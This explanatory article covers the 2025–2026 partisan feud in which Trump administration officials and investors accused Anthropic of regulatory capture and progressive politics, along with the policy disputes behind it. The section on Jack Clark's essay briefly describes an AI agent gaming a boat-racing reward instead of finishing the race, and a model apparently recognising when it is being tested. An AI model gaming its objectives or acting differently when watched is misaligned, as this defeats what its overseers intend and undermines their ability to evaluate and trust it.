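# Partisan attacks on Anthropic and AI safety groups as ideologically captured

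## Who accuses whom, and of what?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude family of AI models. In 2025, Trump administration officials and technology investors accused it of stoking fear of AI to win regulation that would shut out its competitors. They also accused it of promoting "woke" politics, and traced its conduct to Democratic donors and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much of the work on AI's dangers. Some made similar accusations against the non-profit groups that do this work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the accusations. Critics were still repeating them in December 2026, after the Pentagon had broken with the company and after the midterm elections.

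### Anthropic

People who had left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. Among them were Amodei and his sister Daniela, who had disagreed with OpenAI's direction, particularly its ventures with Microsoft. Anthropic is now one of the leading frontier AI developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A May 2026 funding round valued it at $965 billion, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026).

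Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that this form lets directors pursue profit for shareholders alongside the interests of people the company affects and a public mission written into its charter. Anthropic's charter commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an additional body that the company designed, with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and who choose some of its directors and will eventually choose most of them.

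Anthropic's reputation as the "safety-focused" developer rests mainly on its own account of why it exists. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did, perhaps within a decade, and that the company was not confident this would go well. It argued that researchers need the most powerful models to study the most serious dangers, since some may appear only in systems close to human ability. Anthropic therefore builds the technology it warns about, and it acknowledged that research done for safety might speed up the release of dangerous systems.

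Critics outside the partisan quarrel also doubt the label. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's statement, Matuschak complained that the statement never discusses the incentives of founders, funders and employees, who all stand to gain from going faster. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argued that Anthropic's leaders had let investors and staff believe they would not push the frontier forward, and then did so. The post said employees should treat Anthropic as an ordinary frontier developer.

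### The beliefs at odds

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, and the name also covers the people and groups who do that work or argue for it. The harms include misuse, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon, and loss of human control. Anthropic compares the second danger to chess, where a novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. People who supervise a system more competent than themselves may likewise not notice in time if it pursues goals that conflict with theirs. Competition increases the danger, because companies or countries in a race may deploy systems they have no good reason to trust. How likely any of this is remains unsettled even within the field. In 2023 Anthropic declined to predict whether existing techniques would prove nearly sufficient or the problem would prove unsolvable. The accusers object chiefly to the campaigns for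 laws that some people in AI safety run, and less to the technical research that others do.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. It began around 2010 among philosophers and people who compared charities by their results, and its members give to causes such as malaria prevention and animal welfare. Many of them came to think that advanced AI could endanger everyone alive and that very few people were working on the problem, so a donation there would do an unusual amount of good. For this reason, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, became a large funder of AI safety groups. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. People can worry about AI without being effective altruists, and many effective altruists work on other causes.

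Accelerationists hold that AI should advance as fast as possible and that most regulation of it does harm. They argue that delay also hurts people, by postponing cures and leaving the economy poorer. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that AI companies should build as quickly as they can, and warned that the big ones would use talk of risk to obtain a government-protected cartel. Accelerationists in the Trump administration also argue that if the United States slows down, China will overtake it.

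Both camps expect AI to be very powerful. They disagree about whether it would be worse to release a dangerous system or hold back a useful one, and therefore about who must prove their case before a model is released. They also disagree about how concentrated control of AI should be. David Sacks, Anthropic's most prominent critic, wrote in August 2026 that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks's own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize", as Kahn reported.

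### The accusers

Sacks is a former PayPal executive who co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures in 2017 and co-hosts the *All-In* podcast. In December 2024 Trump named him White House "czar", or lead adviser, for AI and cryptocurrency. Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024) described him as one of Trump's most prominent Silicon Valley fundraisers and a close associate of incoming vice president JD Vance.

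Sacks kept business interests while he held the post. In September 2025 Senator Warren, a Democratic opponent who was investigating him, wrote to him that he was "deeply invested" in companies his decisions could affect, and that the White House had waived ethics restrictions to allow it (Office of Senator Warren, 2025).

Accounts differ on when Sacks left his post as White House AI and crypto czar. Bose (2026), in *White House AI czar Sacks to step down, moves to advisory role*, reported that Sacks announced his departure on 26 March 2026, having used up the 130 days that a special government employee may work in a year. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reported that an administration official confirmed it the same day. But a senior White House adviser had told Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* that Sacks would keep the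 czar's duties, and CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* dates his exit to May. The March date is better supported because it comes from Sacks himself. He stayed on as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, so when he later attacked Anthropic, he was no longer czar but was still advising the president.

His position is milder than his phrases suggest. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), an article that takes his side, quotes him on a May 2025 podcast calling mass job loss and uncontrollable AI legitimate worries but "hyped up to a level that there's simply no evidence for". He suspected an "agenda" behind Anthropic's warnings. In September 2026 he told CBS News that developers must make their products safe or step aside for people who can. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*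 (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted to keep the industry in check through product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for the harm their goods cause. He opposes a government agency that would test models and approve them before release.

In October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, then the senior White House policy adviser on AI, attacked what he called an "AI safety industrial complex". *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported his complaint that safety groups were using their influence in California to write AI law for the whole country. Krishnan held the White House post from January 2025 to the end of June 2026. He had previously been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, where he opened a London office to invest in AI and cryptocurrency, according to the Milken Institute's *Sriram Krishnan*. The Next Web's *Trump’s top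 AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* reported that he planned to set up an outside institution to continue shaping AI policy after leaving office.

Andreessen held no government post in 2025, though he had backed Trump in the 2024 election. In March 2026 Trump appointed him to the advisory council that Sacks co-chairs. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) lists one university scientist among the council's first 13 members; nearly all the others were current or former heads of technology companies, including Meta and Nvidia. Andreessen had made a general form of the accusation against large AI companies in his essay, two years before Sacks made it against Anthropic. His firm also invests in AI start-ups, and rules that raise a start-up's costs lower the value of the firm's shares in it.

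An interest of this kind is a reason to check what a person says, but not a reason to think it false. Anthropic's defenders have interests too. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor, called the company "one of the good guys" in October 2025, when he was a partner at Greylock, a venture firm that by his own account had invested in it. Anthropic itself has more money at stake in AI regulation than any of them.

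### The three charges

Sacks's main accusation against Anthropic is regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the regulated firms, or some of them, instead of the public. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic "is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* reported. As Kahn explains the alleged strategy, Anthropic frightens the government into strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, and start-ups and open-source developers, who release their models for anyone to run, drop out of the market.

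This accusation holds only if the rules Anthropic supports burden its rivals more than itself, and it supports them partly because of that advantage. An unequal burden alone would prove little, because almost any rule is easier for a large company, which can spread compliance costs over more revenue, and a sincere supporter of safety rules may profit from them by accident. Amodei answers that the company favours rules with exemptions for smaller developers. Such exemptions protect a start-up below the threshold, but a competitor just above it could still be at a disadvantage. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy". This claim about influence holds only if state legislatures would have done markedly less without the company.

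The charge of progressive politics goes back to earlier Republican policy. In its 2024 platform, the party accused President Biden's executive order on AI of imposing "Radical Leftwing Ideas". Accusers use "woke AI" for both AI systems and AI rules that they say impose progressive views, and the two claims need different evidence. The claim about Claude would require its answers on disputed political questions to lean left consistently, and further than the answers of competing models. If other models leaned just as far, the finding would be about chatbots in general and not Anthropic. The word "promoting" also suggests that the company intended the lean, or knew of it and did not correct it.

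Critics who call the company's lobbying partisan would have to point to a provision that imposes a progressive view. Anthropic supported SB 53, California's 2025 law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols, a requirement that does not obviously favor either party. Amodei once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", as Nolan noted, but an executive's opinion of Trump is poor evidence of how Claude answers users or what a bill contains.

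The accusation about donors and staff offers a cause for the conduct that the other two allege. Krishnan argued in October 2025 that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had long been allies of the left and were angry at losing influence. Sacks answered Hoffman's praise of Anthropic by calling Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". The ties are easy to show, but the accusers would also have to show that these people wanted partisan results and that Anthropic would have behaved differently without them. People who already feared advanced AI may have joined effective altruism and founded Anthropic for the same reason, and the accusers would have to rule this out, because in that case the movement did not steer the company. If Anthropic neither seeks to hobble competitors nor promotes progressive politics, there is no such conduct for its ties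 to donors and staff to explain.

The word "donor" can mean someone who gives to AI safety charities, someone who gives to Democratic campaigns or, loosely, someone who has bought shares in Anthropic. Hoffman gives to Democrats and, through Greylock, has a financial interest in the company. An investor's support for Anthropic fits a commercial motive at least as well as a political one.

### Two kinds of capture

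Critics who call Anthropic "ideologically captured" mean that a movement has taken control of the company's judgement, so that it acts on the movement's beliefs even where they cost it money. Critics who accuse it of "regulatory capture" mean that Anthropic is itself the captor, taking control of the government's rule-making for commercial advantage.

The charges of ideological capture and self-serving lobbying are separate, and either could be true without the other. A firm with no politics might lobby for an expensive licence because it can afford one and its competitors cannot, while a firm full of believers might back a law that slows only its own products. The charges are also in some tension, since "fear-mongering" implies that Anthropic does not quite believe its warnings, whereas an ideologue believes them too much. Both could still be true, because people find it easy to believe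 in a policy that also pays them, and a company could hold its views sincerely while shaping the rules in its favour. But evidence for one charge does not support the other. Left-leaning answers from a chatbot would not show whether a licensing rule harms start-ups, and a self-serving licensing rule would not show that its sponsor is progressive.

### Timeline

- **2021:** Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
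- **December 2024:** Trump names Sacks White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.
- **July 2025:** Congress passes Trump's budget law without the state-law moratorium, a proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Amodei had opposed it.
- **14 October 2025:** Sacks publicly accuses Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy.
- **Early 2026:** The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that using its products endangers national security.
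- **26 March 2026:** Sacks announces that he is leaving the czar's post. He remains co-chair of the president's science and technology council.
- **August 2026:** Sacks renews the capture charge and says Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. Amodei replies at length on X.
- **3 November 2026:** The United States holds its midterm elections.

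## How did the dispute become a public feud in October 2025?

Sacks started the public feud on 14 October 2025 by accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture in response to an essay by Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and head of policy. Anthropic and the White House had already been at odds for about five months, mainly over whether states could regulate AI and which countries could buy American chips. Some of the resentment was older and had little to do with Anthropic.

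### Resentments from 2023 and 2024

In October 2023, four months after his essay warning of a cartel, Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He wrote that slowing AI down would cost lives, and that preventing an AI that could have saved people was a form of murder. He also listed ideas he considered enemies of progress, including "existential risk" (a danger to humanity's survival), "tech ethics", "social responsibility" and ESG, the practice of investing by environmental and social criteria. American conservatives were already campaigning against ESG, so a conservative reading the list could easily see AI safety as another progressive cause.

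That month Politico reported on effective altruist money in Washington. Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the fellows might focus lawmakers on distant catastrophes and on rules that suited the leading AI companies.

President Biden signed his executive order on AI at the end of the same month. It required companies to tell the federal government when they trained models above a certain size. According to Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*, the AI safety movement had influenced the order. Some people in the field concede the general point, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk. He disliked Sacks's attack on Anthropic but agreed that AI safety groups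 had lobbied and had influenced the Biden administration in particular. His remarks appear in *AI #138 Part 2*, a long commentary by thezvi, a blogger who openly sides against Sacks.

Many technology investors disliked Biden's approach, and Andreessen gave it as a reason for backing Trump. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss that Biden officials had said the government would let only a few large companies build advanced AI, under its close control, and had advised him not to fund AI start-ups. This is his own recollection, given after the election. Reid Hoffman, a Democrat on the other side of the quarrel, also thought his party had mishandled the industry, and said on a podcast that Democrats "really did alienate a section of Silicon Valley" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *One of Silicon Valley’s most prominent Democrats*). Hoffman had praised Biden's order, which Trump rescinded shortly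 after taking office, and he dismissed the complaints about "woke AI" as "noises", according to Semafor's *Railing against ‘woke AI’ hurts American success, Reid Hoffman says*. Sacks and others were then complaining about image generators that had drawn the American Founding Fathers as people of colour.

### Vance's speech and the state-law moratorium

Vice President Vance made the regulatory capture argument in February 2025, eight months before Sacks's post. He told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush their future competitors, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. (The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Many Trump officials believed at the time that fears about AI's capabilities were greatly exaggerated,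 and Sacks spoke of a "doomer industrial complex".

The administration and Anthropic first clashed over legislation. On 13 May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a provision that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". States could still have passed such laws, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* called this unlikely if they could not enforce them.

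The provision covered far more than frontier models. It would have blocked both existing and new state laws, and its definition of AI included facial recognition, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. It would also have applied to rules on the use of AI in hiring, housing and government benefits. The provision was part of Trump's main tax and spending bill, which the House passed 215 to 214 on 22 May, as Sullivan (2025) reported in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*. The Senate's version, released on 5 June, tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so states would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws to get it.

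Supporters of the moratorium said that fifty sets of rules would confuse companies and slow them down. States considered about 600 AI bills in 2024 and enacted about 100, by Albergotti's count. More than 1,000 were pending in mid-2025, according to Tene's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that OpenAI and Google pushed for the moratorium. Andreessen, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Palmer Luckey of the weapons maker Anduril favoured it, according to Bellan's *US Senate removes controversial ‘AI moratorium’ from budget bill* (2025).

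Anthropic lobbied members of Congress against the moratorium. The company called it "too blunt", as Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted. It said it preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but states should not have to wait for Congress to write one. When Albergotti revealed the lobbying on 30 May, officials working on AI policy were already angry and had come to see the company as an obstacle. Because the moratorium was part of the president's most important bill, officials could treat Anthropic's objection to that one provision as opposition to the whole bill.

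Some Republicans also opposed the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about its effect on state laws on child safety and consumer privacy. She negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, that would cut the ban to five years and exempt certain state laws, Inside Privacy reported. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, saying in a statement to MeriTalk that the text could still let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene, then one of Trump's best-known supporters, threatened to vote against the whole bill if the moratorium stayed in, according to CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025). The House had passed the bill by a single vote, so her vote mattered. Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, also opposed the moratorium.

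On 1 July the Republican-led Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) reported that Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it. Blackburn had sponsored the amendment with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell presented the result as a defence of "good state consumer protection laws".

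The margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium, presumably because he knew he had lost, and other senators may have done the same. But the moratorium could not have failed in that Senate without Republican opposition, and Blackburn opposed it for reasons other than the catastrophic risks that worry Anthropic. Albergotti had written in May that Anthropic's lobbying probably would not make much difference because the measure already faced high hurdles. Anthropic was on the winning side, but the public record does not show that the company decided the result.

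### Chips, hires and surveillance

The Biden administration had restricted sales of advanced American chips to China, which needs them to train competitive AI models. Its AI diffusion rule also limited sales to Gulf states. In May 2025 the Trump administration reversed the Gulf policy and agreed to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of chips. Albergotti reported that officials argued this would draw both countries closer to the United States and crowd China out of the region. They also expected Gulf money to help pay for American data centres.

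Ben Buchanan, a former Biden official who had helped design the diffusion rule and was by then advising Anthropic, opposed the deal. Clark was less hostile in public. At a conference that month, he accepted the case for building an American-led network of data centres abroad, but he compared the centres to factories that can make both cars and tanks, and said that security in some host countries would need very close scrutiny.

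The disagreement over China was plainer. Nolan reported that Amodei criticised the administration's handling of chip exports and urged tighter controls to keep chips from China on national security grounds. Anthropic also stands to gain from such controls, since they hold back its Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers. Sacks agreed that China was the main competitor, but he wanted American companies to move faster with fewer rules at home. The administration also hoped that selling chips to friendly governments would tie those governments to the United States.

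His position also had Republican support. In October 2025, the same month that Sacks attacked Anthropic, the Republican-led Senate voted to tighten chip sales by attaching the GAIN AI Act to its annual defence bill. According to thezvi, the measure would require chip makers to offer advanced chips to American firms before selling them to countries of concern.

At a White House meeting in the spring, officials also complained that Anthropic had hired Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, who had both worked on technology policy under Biden. Anthropic's policy staff also included people who had worked for Republicans, among them the analyst Benjamin Merkel and the lobbyist Mary Croghan. Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years annoyed the same officials.

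In September a dispute arose over how the government could use Claude. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits domestic surveillance, and the company had refused requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies. The policy limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use the models, according to *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use* (Albergotti, 2025). Some contractors had no good alternative because Claude was sometimes the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work.

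Two senior officials, speaking anonymously, said they worried that Anthropic was enforcing its policy selectively for political reasons. They also called the policy vague, with some justification, since it did not define domestic surveillance. OpenAI's policy prohibited only "unauthorized" monitoring, which seemed to leave room for lawful police work. But Anthropic's restriction had been in force for a long time, which makes it less likely that the company devised it to obstruct this administration. Albergotti's report contains no example of Anthropic allowing one agency what it refused to another.

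### Clark's essay

*Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) is a talk that Clark gave at an AI conference in Berkeley and later published. He began with a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find real creatures, while others spend "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade them that they see a mere tool.

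Clark used "optimism" to mean the expectation that AI will keep improving quickly. He had watched systems gain abilities for a decade as companies used more computing power on them, and he no longer saw technical obstacles ahead. He described the systems as grown more than made, since developers set the conditions and get something too complex for them to have designed. Anthropic's tests of its latest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had shown a jump in "situational awareness", roughly meaning signs that the model can tell what it is and when someone is testing it. He added that his argument did not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

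Clark had two main reasons for his fear. The first was that developers cannot reliably give a system the goals they intend. In 2016 he and Amodei, then colleagues at OpenAI, described an AI they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The program earned points for hitting certain targets, so it kept circling and ramming them, repeatedly setting the boat on fire and never finishing the race. Clark sees the same problem in chatbots trained to satisfy a rough measure of helpfulness. The second reason was that AI had begun to help design its successors. In 2025 it was writing useful parts of their code, though it was not yet improving itself without people.

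In the short policy section, Clark said he wanted AI companies to listen more to workers, religious leaders and the wider public. He urged people to force companies to publish data on employment, mental health, child safety and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. He did not name a bill or propose a licence. He also wanted to tell "far more people" what worried the industry, and he observed that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". In context, he was predicting that a crisis would come and arguing that disclosure rules should be in place before it did, but a reader who already distrusted Anthropic could take these two passages for a plan to use fear.

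### From 13 to 21 October

Clark's essay appeared on Monday 13 October. On Tuesday Sacks quoted it on X, without saying which of its arguments was wrong, and made the two claims that started the feud. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports his claims that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering" and that it was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

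The second claim, that Anthropic was principally responsible for the state "frenzy", is easier to check. State legislatures had taken up hundreds of AI bills in 2024, and thezvi could recall only one state AI bill that Anthropic had ever endorsed outright, SB 53. Anthropic had helped keep the states free to legislate by opposing the moratorium, but 99 senators had opposed it too. Many of the bills were on narrow subjects, so the count may exaggerate the "frenzy", but so many bills are hard to attribute mainly to one company.

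Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He replied to Sacks on X in a friendly tone and offered to work with him. He wrote that Anthropic had learned from its start-up customers that simple rules with an exemption for small companies would help the whole industry. He thought the federal government was the best place to set those rules, and he compared disclosure by AI companies to the labels on food and medicine.

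Several people in the field defended Clark's sincerity. An employee of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI who posts as Roon said Anthropic's people obviously meant what they wrote. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that nobody would publish something that sounded so strange to ordinary readers unless they believed it. Their argument is stronger against the charge of "fear-mongering" than against the charge of "capture".

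On Wednesday 15 October a Bloomberg columnist, Lee (2025), wrote in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that Sacks had intensified a frustration that had been building for months. In reply, Sacks denied that he was targeting the company and pointed out that the White House had recently approved the Claude app for government use. He said Anthropic's "government affairs and media strategy" was to present itself "consistently as a foe of the Trump administration" (Axios, *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*, 2025). His examples included its articles against the moratorium and parts of the administration's chip policy, as well as its Biden-era hires, according to *As Anthropic tries to maintain up with OpenAI*, a reworded copy of a CNBC report.

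Krishnan joined in the same week. Besides complaining about the left and California, he asked AI safety groups how many of their employees thought the chance of an AI catastrophe was below 10 per cent, and why organisations such as Open Philanthropy funded most of the people who forecast AI progress. He suspected that the groups filtered evidence to fit their beliefs. He also imagined someone in 1997 stopping a useful technology, Google's search method, after judging it a threat to mankind because it might help people make biological weapons.

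Even critics of Sacks found some of this reasonable. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that forecasters had not always drawn on a wide enough range of expertise, and that parts of the field had relied too much on very short timelines. thezvi replied that few people had raised such alarms about search engines, but people had worried about AI long before it worked. He also noted that Open Philanthropy had given $863,143 to a project of Arvind Narayanan, one of the sceptics Krishnan had told safety groups to consult.

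On Monday 20 October, Hoffman defended Anthropic on X. 404 Media reports that he posted the thread the day before Amodei's own statement. Hoffman listed Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI as companies trying to deploy AI safely, and criticized other labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist". Sacks replied by attacking Hoffman's funding of opposition to Trump. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, a company Hoffman had not listed, endorsed Sacks's reply in one word. Hoffman answered that Sacks had evidently not read the post. In Nolan's account, this part of the exchange contained almost nothing about state law or chips.

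By then Sacks had also accused Anthropic of using Democratic-led states such as California to bring in "Woke AI" along with other regulation. He had argued on his podcast on 3 October that blue states would ban "algorithmic discrimination", or software decisions that disadvantage protected groups, and that developers would respond by building diversity policies into their models. SB 53 does not ban algorithmic discrimination, so to connect Anthropic with "woke AI" through state law, Sacks would have had to show that the company also supported the discrimination laws. Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium did protect those laws, along with every other state AI law, but Blackburn and Greene had opposed the moratorium too.

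Amodei published a conciliatory statement on 21 October, in which he quoted Vance with approval.

### A policy dispute or party hostility?

Both sides said they wanted a national standard. They disagreed about what should happen until Congress passed one, which mattered because Congress had shown little sign of doing so. The moratorium would have suspended most state AI rules for up to ten years with no federal rules to replace them. Without it, companies faced the patchwork of state rules that Sacks warned about.

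Sacks and Clark also disagreed about the technology itself. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and described a real philosophical divide. Sacks saw gradual progress in a competitive market, with machines that still fail at simple tasks and need people to supervise them. Clark thought AI might learn to improve itself and then advance much faster. Someone who expects gradual progress will see a safety law as a burden with little benefit, while someone who expects AI to improve itself may think the same law too weak. Albergotti also cited Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator who accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but calls the company hypocritical, because its reputation for safety makes building dangerous AI look acceptable.

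The order of events supports the view that policy caused the quarrel. Officials were angry in May, while Anthropic was lobbying against a measure they wanted. The Senate removed that measure in July. California's governor signed SB 53 at the end of September, and Sacks attacked Anthropic two weeks later. *Anthropic makes waves in DC*, a newsletter from the political newspaper The Hill, reported that officials who favoured a hands-off approach chafed at Anthropic's calls for caution. Officials have a harder time telling Congress that regulation would ruin the industry when a leading AI company is asking for some regulation.

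Some evidence also suggests that party hostility played a part. Amodei had publicly supported Kamala Harris for president, and Axios noted his absence from White House technology events that OpenAI and other rivals attended. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still attributed much of Anthropic's trouble to Amodei's refusal to court the administration in the usual ways. thezvi reports that shortly before the feud, Sacks had praised SB 53 as a possible model for a national framework. If so, Anthropic's support for that law can hardly explain why the attack was so fierce.

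Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI does not distinguish between the two explanations, because OpenAI differed from Anthropic in both favouring the moratorium and cultivating ties with the White House. A better test would be a company that opposed the moratorium but stayed friendly with Trump, or one that supported it and backed Harris, but no leading developer is a clear example of either.

thezvi suggests that Sacks was using party hostility to serve his policy. On this reading, he attacked Anthropic as a left-wing company in order to persuade Republicans, many of whom disliked the moratorium, that opposing state AI laws was the loyal position. It would explain why he brought up "Woke AI" and blue states after losing a vote in which nearly every Republican senator had gone against him. thezvi infers the motive from Sacks's behaviour and has no direct evidence of it, and Sacks may simply have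 believed what he wrote.

The policy dispute explains the start of the quarrel better than party loyalty does, because officials complained about lobbying and chip policy months before the insults on X. Party loyalty still played a part at that stage, as the complaints about former Biden staff show. It explains more of what happened in October, when Clark offered to cooperate on a federal standard and Sacks then called Anthropic a foe of the administration.

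## Is Anthropic's support for regulation an attempt at regulatory capture?

Sacks's charge is weak against the laws Anthropic has backed so far, because they place their main duties on companies of Anthropic's size and largely spare start-ups. It is stronger against what Anthropic has proposed since June 2026, a federal body that could stop the release of a dangerous model. Economists have long warned that established firms tend to win influence over such bodies.

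Critics who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture may mean that it wants to shut out competitors, that the rules it supports already do so, or that those rules could do so later.

### Where the idea comes from

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out the standard account of regulatory capture in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that industries usually seek regulation themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit, whereas many people had assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. A government can give firms what they cannot easily get alone, including subsidies, fixed prices and barriers against new competitors. The firms tend to win because they are few and each has a great deal at stake, while each member of the public loses too little to organise against them.

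Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that decided which airlines could fly which routes. It had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, uses the same agency as a warning about Anthropic. The comparison is loose because the board judged whether the market needed another airline, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei takes as his model, certifies that aircraft are safe. But a safety agency can also keep newcomers out if its approval is slow or expensive.

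Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983) how a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs. If the measure raises competitors' costs more, they produce less or charge more, and the firm can raise its own price or take their customers. The firm profits if this brings in more than it spends on complying. Anthropic's willingness to accept the costs of regulation is therefore weak evidence that it has no commercial motive.

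Bruce Yandle, a former Federal Trade Commission official, argued in "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983) that a regulation can draw support from both moral and financial motives. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers liked the bans because they closed the legal shops for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also enriched the bootleggers. Yandle described two separate groups, but Anthropic's critics see both motives in one company. Even if everyone at Anthropic supports regulation for moral reasons, the rules they want could still benefit the company commercially.

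### When a rule favours a firm

A rule favours a firm over a rival when it costs the rival more in proportion to revenue. Let c be the yearly cost of the rule to the firm and r the firm's revenue, and let C and R be the same amounts for the rival. The condition is:

C/R > c/r

If both pay the same fixed cost, the condition holds whenever the firm is larger than the rival.

Suppose a rule costs every developer $2 million a year in staff, testing and legal work, a figure invented for illustration. The largest developer has $7 billion in revenue, which was Anthropic's annual rate in October 2025 according to *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). The smallest has $20 million.

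| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $7 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| $600 million | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| $20 million | 10% | 0% |

The smallest firm pays a share of its revenue 350 times as large as the biggest firm's if there is no exemption. An exemption removes that cost and gives the smallest firm a slight advantage. It does not help the company with $600 million in revenue, which pays about 12 times the share that the largest firm pays. That is a third of one per cent of its revenue, which would hardly ruin it, though a much more expensive rule might. The gap also widens as the largest firm grows. Kahn relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had reached $65 billion by August 2026, and $2 million is about 0.003 per cent of that.

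The condition measures who carries the heavier burden, but a company profits only if it gains the burdened rival's customers. Most start-ups build products on models such as Claude and do not compete with Anthropic. Amodei wrote in October 2025 that harming these customers would make no sense. He is right about them, but his answer does not cover the few start-ups that train their own large models.

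### California's two bills

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to write safety plans, pay for outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the bill would also have put duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power.

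In July 2024 Anthropic told legislators it would support the bill only if they changed it. It asked them to sharply narrow the state's power to act against a developer before any harm had occurred, and to drop a planned agency, the Frontier Model Division. It preferred that companies be held liable after a catastrophe, with courts considering how good their safety plans had been. Legislators accepted several of these changes. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits likely outweighed its risks (GZERO Media, 2024), but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

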